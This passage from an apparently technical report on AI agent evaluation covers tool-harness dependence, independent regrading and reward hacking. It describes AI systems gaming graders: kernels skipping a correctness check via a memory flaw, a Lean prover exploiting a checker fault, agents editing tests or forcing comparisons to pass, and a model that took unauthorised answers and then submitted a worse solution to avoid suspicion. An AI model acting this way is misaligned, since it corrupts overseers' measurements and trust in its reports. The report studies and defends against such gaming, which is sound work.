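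The experiment gives much less information about transfer. All three models scored 1.3% in ALFWorld, or one success in 80 games, so their scores had almost no room to fall. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help. The recordings suggest that the problem was instead a failure to search, which a familiar harness would not fix. In one game, a trained agent that needed an apple picked up the first object it found, a potato, and kept trying to use it. The experiment did not include WebShop, where Xi and colleagues had seen the large fall, so their explanation for that result remains open.

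### Invented fields in an edit tool

A possible case in commercial models involves Pi, a coding harness whose edit tool can make several replacements in one call. Each replacement is an object with two fields, oldText and newText. In July 2026, Armin Ronacher reported in *Better Models* that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that the schema doesn't contain, such as requireUnique, matchCase or oldText2. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models did not add such fields, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tested.

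In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the text to find and the replacement text were both correct. The failure also depended on the conversation. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a short request to edit a file and needed another user's recorded sessions. When Opus 4.8 continued one of those sessions, about 20% of its attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from that session halved the failure rate.

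*Strict decoding* eliminated the failure in Ronacher's runs. As the model writes one token at a time, the server blocks any token that would break the tool schema. After the newText field, the model can close the object but can't start another field.

Ronacher suggests that the models add invented fields because they were trained in a harness that tolerates malformed calls. Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, has a simpler edit tool, with one old string, one new string and an optional flag for replacing every match. Ronacher examined the program's compressed code and found that it accepts alternative argument names, repairs some malformed text and silently drops unknown fields. If the newer models trained in Claude Code or something like it, a call with an invented field would still have worked and been rewarded, so training would have done little to remove the habit. The models may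 also have learned that an edit often ends with one optional field, and guess a name for it when they use Pi's schema.

The explanation is plausible, and the tool-schema study by Liu and colleagues gives it some indirect support, since their model handled an unfamiliar schema better after training in an environment that rejected invalid calls. But Ronacher had no direct evidence about how Anthropic trained these models. The success of strict decoding doesn't identify the cause, because strict decoding would block extra fields whatever produced them. The newer models might instead be worse at writing nested data after a long string, or something in the recorded sessions might prompt the mistake.

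### Testing the explanation

To test whether training in a harness that tolerates unknown fields can cause the fault, researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same coding tasks, one in a harness that drops unknown fields and the other in a harness that rejects them and returns an error. Both copies would then continue the same recorded sessions in Pi, with strict decoding off. If only the copy trained in the tolerant harness invents fields more often than the starting model, that training can cause the fault. To show that this happened to Claude, Anthropic would need to run the sessions on versions of the model from before and after its training with tools.

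Outsiders can test parts of the explanation by changing one detail of Pi's edit tool at a time:

| Change to the edit tool | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Add a real optional flag to each replacement | The model uses the flag and invents fewer names |
| Use Claude Code's field names but keep the list of replacements | Fewer invented fields, if familiar names matter |
| Use Pi's field names but allow only one replacement, without a list | Invented fields persist, if nesting is not the cause |

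As a control, the tester can make the same change to an unrelated tool, which would show whether any altered schema has a similar effect. The tester needs about 72 continuations for each version of the tool to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 5%. These should come from several users' sessions, because the 20% rate comes from only one user.

Even a clear result from these changes would show only that the model favors one form of edit tool, not whether that preference came from training in Claude Code or from code and documentation in its earlier training data.

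### Training in more than one harness

If training in a single harness makes a model depend on it, the obvious remedy is to vary the harness during training. The experiments with mixed tool schemas described earlier support this, although the improvement was largest on the kinds of change included in training. A developer would need to vary more than names and schemas, because harnesses also differ in how they shorten the conversation, what their error messages contain and whether they accept malformed calls.

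Adding a new harness late in training may be less effective than using it throughout. Kim and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness and trained it further in the rich one, using 20% of the original training budget. Its success rate in the rich harness rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained there throughout. The second model also had more training in the rich harness, so the gap could be due to the amount of that training, its timing or both.

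The held-out harness used to check such training should reject malformed calls, even if the training harnesses repair them. Otherwise the test could miss the habit that Ronacher found.

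## Scoring the same work with an independent grader

A tester can take an agent's finished work, such as a program or a proof, and score it again with a different grader. Because the work is identical both times, any change in the verdict comes from the graders. This is simpler than testing the agent in a new harness, where the tester has to run it again and its actions may differ from the first time.

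### Choosing a second grader

For code, the tester can show the agent some of the tests and hold back the rest. A program that recognises the visible inputs and returns stored answers will fail the hidden tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* scores thousands of attempts by three frontier models on held-back tasks as well as on the proxy measure the agents were trying to improve.

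Hidden and visible tests often run in the same test program, so an agent that tampers with that program can pass both. To prevent this, the tester can run the tests in a fresh environment, copying in only the files the agent was supposed to change.

Someone can also write a second checker from the task's specification without looking at the original tests. This can reveal mistakes in those tests, although two people working separately may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A newer version of the original checker takes almost no effort to run, but it corrects only the faults its developers have found.

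People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that reached 40% success on a task where earlier methods had often failed, finding a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers read the recordings and saw that the agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the success check accepted any that looked like the Oracle. Human review is slow, so testers usually review a sample, which should include some of the highest scores.

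If the second grader is a language model, it should see the work but not the agent's description of it. In a system called ACES, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the code.

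### Reading two sets of verdicts

Suppose a model writes 200 programs, and a second grader scores them after the original tests:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests pass | 120 | 30 |
| Original tests fail | 4 | 46 |

The model scores 75% on the original tests and 62% with the second grader. But some of the 30 programs in the top right may be correct, because the second grader also makes mistakes. The tester can measure its error rates by giving it reference solutions and deliberately broken programs. Let m be the share of correct work that it rejects and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. If q is the share of programs that are really correct, the share it accepts should be

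p = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f, which gives q = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose the second grader rejects 10% of correct programs (m) and passes 5% of incorrect ones (f). It passed 120 of the 150 programs that passed the original tests, so p is 0.80 and q, the estimated share that are correct, is 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. About 132 of the 150 are therefore correct and 18 are false passes. About 13 of the second grader's 30 rejections were correct programs that it wrongly rejected. The same calculation finds about 2 correct programs among the 50 that failed the original tests. In total, about 134 of the 200 programs are correct, so the model's true score is about 67%, between the two graders' figures.

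False passes alone don't show that training made the model rely on a weakness in the tests, since any programmer can write a wrong program that happens to pass. The untrained model can serve as the reference agent. Suppose it passed 100 of the 200 tasks and the second grader accepted 90 of those, as expected if all 100 were correct. Training then added 50 passes, of which about 18 were false.

This calculation assumes that the second grader has the same error rates on these programs as on the deliberately broken ones. If both graders have the same weakness, work that fooled one is more likely to fool the other. With f at 50% instead of 5%, the same table would imply about 38 false passes instead of 18. A tester should therefore measure f on work known to have fooled the original grader, if any exists.

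### Programs that skipped the correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI released a system that writes *CUDA kernels*, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Several language models rewrite an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a kernel and then propose faster versions. A grader compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed, and the best correct kernels become examples for the next round. The search keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit a flaw in the grader just as training can, even though the language models don't change.

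*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 operations. The median speed-up among those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. Sakana published more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could check them.

Within days, a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check (Import AI, *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models*, 2025). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers could not confirm the claimed speed-ups, and that Sakana acknowledged the flaw and apologised. The company had already thrown out some early results because kernels reused answers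 left over from a PyTorch run. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update of the benchmark Sakana used, describes a similar trick in which a kernel computes nothing and passes because of reused memory.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed with a stricter benchmark. It tests each kernel on several sets of inputs and starting values, instead of the single input configuration used before. Lange, Sun and colleagues also ran their improved system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. They list 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed.

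Cheating explains only part of that fall. Most of the 88 tasks are on the lists because the PyTorch version was needlessly slow. One kernel ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch because it multiplied by a diagonal matrix efficiently. Another ran 124 times as fast on a task whose last steps give the same answer for every input, so the kernel could fill in a constant. Both kernels would succeed in any faithful copy of their tasks, so these are cases of badly stated goals, like the boat race in CoastRunners. The memory exploit is different because a correct evaluation program would reject it. Leaving out tasks also changes the mix of easy and hard ones, much as dropping flagged episodes did in the can-and-basket study.

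The stricter tests also revealed a narrower kind of dependence. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed on input sizes the search had not used, while a kernel for a more complex operation kept its advantage.

Lange and colleagues also used language models to screen kernels before testing them on hardware. Their accuracy was 73% to 82% on sets of 30 kernels, half of them correct. That accuracy is useful for saving hardware time but too low for final verdicts. If m and f are both 27%, the formula divides by 0.46, so a one-point error in p becomes an error of more than two points in q.

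### Proofs that the checker never checked

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small core program checks every finished proof, and the surrounding software translates what the author typed into a form that the core can read. The core's check should make Lean an excellent grader, but a fault in the surrounding software can keep a proof from reaching the core.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes such a fault in Lean 4.9.0. Lean has a search command that suggests the next step while a person is working. If the command is left in a finished proof, it stands for a missing step, and Lean should give a warning. But when a particular second error also occurred, Lean stopped early, skipped the core check and gave no warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, triggered this fault in several of its "proofs" of university competition problems.

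*LeanTree* (2025) identifies two of DeepSeek's published proofs as incorrect for this reason. It also suggests why the 7-billion-parameter model unexpectedly beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The smaller model may have learned to use the fault during reinforcement learning, while the larger one did not. Counting the proofs that use the fault before and after reinforcement learning would test this explanation. A small model outscoring a much larger one from the same family is a good reason to check the small model's work again.

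*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that can find such proofs. The audit uses Lean to list every assumption a proof relies on, which can expose a missing step. It then runs a perturbation test on the proof itself, removing the suspect command and compiling the proof again. One proof by the same DeepSeek model looked like an ordinary proof by induction, but its main step tried several methods and fell back on the search command. The proof no longer compiled without that fallback.

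A newer version of the checking software can also expose the problem. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that an older interface to Lean accepted some steps without the core check, and a prover exploited this to get 12 incorrect proofs accepted. Lean itself rejects the published example. The updated interface checks the full proof after each step, and the developers also run every proof directly in Lean.

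Updates can also make sound proofs fail, because they rename definitions and change how commands behave. A tester who moves to a newer version should therefore run some known correct proofs in it too. Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof matches its formal statement, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that some benchmark statements are false or ambiguous.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

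METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared software tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written and the model never saw. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. The 4 that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average.

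Four passing attempts are too few to estimate how often passing work is ready to merge. Even if half of it were, a sample of four would contain no mergeable attempts about 6% of the time. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four attempts lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function. The developers' tests measured only the core function, so most of the gap comes from requirements those tests did not cover, not from any exploit.

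METR excluded several other runs in which the agent found the original developer's solution online. A second grader would not have detected the copying, because a copied solution can be entirely correct.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved 68% of the human patches, which work like a reference agent because they show how often the reviewers reject work that is good enough.

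METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this. That is the formula above with m at 32% and f at zero, so it assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. The correction reduced the gap between the models' scores with the tests and with maintainers from 35 points to about 24. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, which are consistent with a true rate between about 54% and 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

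The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue, although with so few issues the true share could be as high as 19%. METR doesn't attribute the gap to a lack of ability, because human developers can revise a patch after criticism and these agents could not. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

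### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

Checking finished work shows how often a model gamed the tests, but not its tendency to try, since an honest solution is often available. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the honest solution by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 where the specification requires 2. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and to stop if it finds a flawed test, so an agent that passes has broken the instructions.

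A language model wrote the altered tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers checked that both the correct patch and an empty patch failed the altered tests. This left 349 tasks, each in two versions. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other kept the right answer and added a contradictory one, so no ordinary program could satisfy both.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory answers. On shorter programming problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a test, returned different answers on successive calls or made every comparison come out as equal.

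The researchers then varied the agents' access and instructions:

- **Hiding the tests** cut the cheating rate to nearly zero but also lowered success on the original tasks, because agents lost useful information.
- **Making the tests read-only** restored that success and stopped agents from editing the tests, though not from using the other tricks.
- **Letting the agent stop and ask for a person** cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
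- **Changing the prompt** cut GPT-5's rate on the shorter, contradictory problems from 92% to 1%.

The last result makes a high cheating rate harder to interpret. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that passed had still followed one of its two instructions. This explanation applies much less to the main results, which used the strictest prompt.

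*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* argues that artificial tasks, such as impossible ones, measure whether models exploit bad specifications, not how they behave on real work. It reports that frontier models also exploit the grader on difficult but realistic optimisation tasks. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code produced explicit exploits on *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for this behavior. Impossible tasks are still useful because the correct verdict is certain, whereas on a realistic task someone has to judge whether a solution was legitimate.

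That certainty also makes these attempts ideal for measuring a second grader's error rate. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review attempts that had passed the impossible tasks. The reviewers missed 11% to 14% of the cheating on the shorter problems, but 35% to 58% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the reviewer accepted an agent's explanation that it returned the wrong value for "backward compatibility".

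All eight models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from newer models. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its answers to match. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A tester who reviewed only perfect scores would miss that attempt. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often current models exploit a grader.

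### One flaw, or whatever the grader rewards

A model that has learned to use one fault in Lean may not have learned that a grader exists, only that a certain command earns reward. Repairing the fault makes this habit useless. A model that works out what its grader rewards is a different problem, because it can look for a new way to satisfy each new grader.

A second grader can't reliably tell an honest model from a reward-seeking one. If the first grader rewards honest work, a reward-seeking model will do honest work, and both graders will accept it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied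 the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
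| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

The documents might have made the late version more responsive to any stated preference, not just the grader's. The researchers tested this with harmless coding choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training continued. When the documents set two other parties against each other, its choices changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the o3 versions came from one training run.

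Learning specific exploits can also make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the belief about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Fixing the flaw that a model exploited in training may therefore not restore its earlier behavior.

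Safety training can have a similar problem if it uses only one kind of test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which is less like the test, cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero. The audits used new situations as well as new scoring. Regrading the old answers would have changed only the scoring, and if those answers really were good, a second grader would have approved them and missed the problem. Developers who train on one safety test therefore also need a held-out test in a different format.
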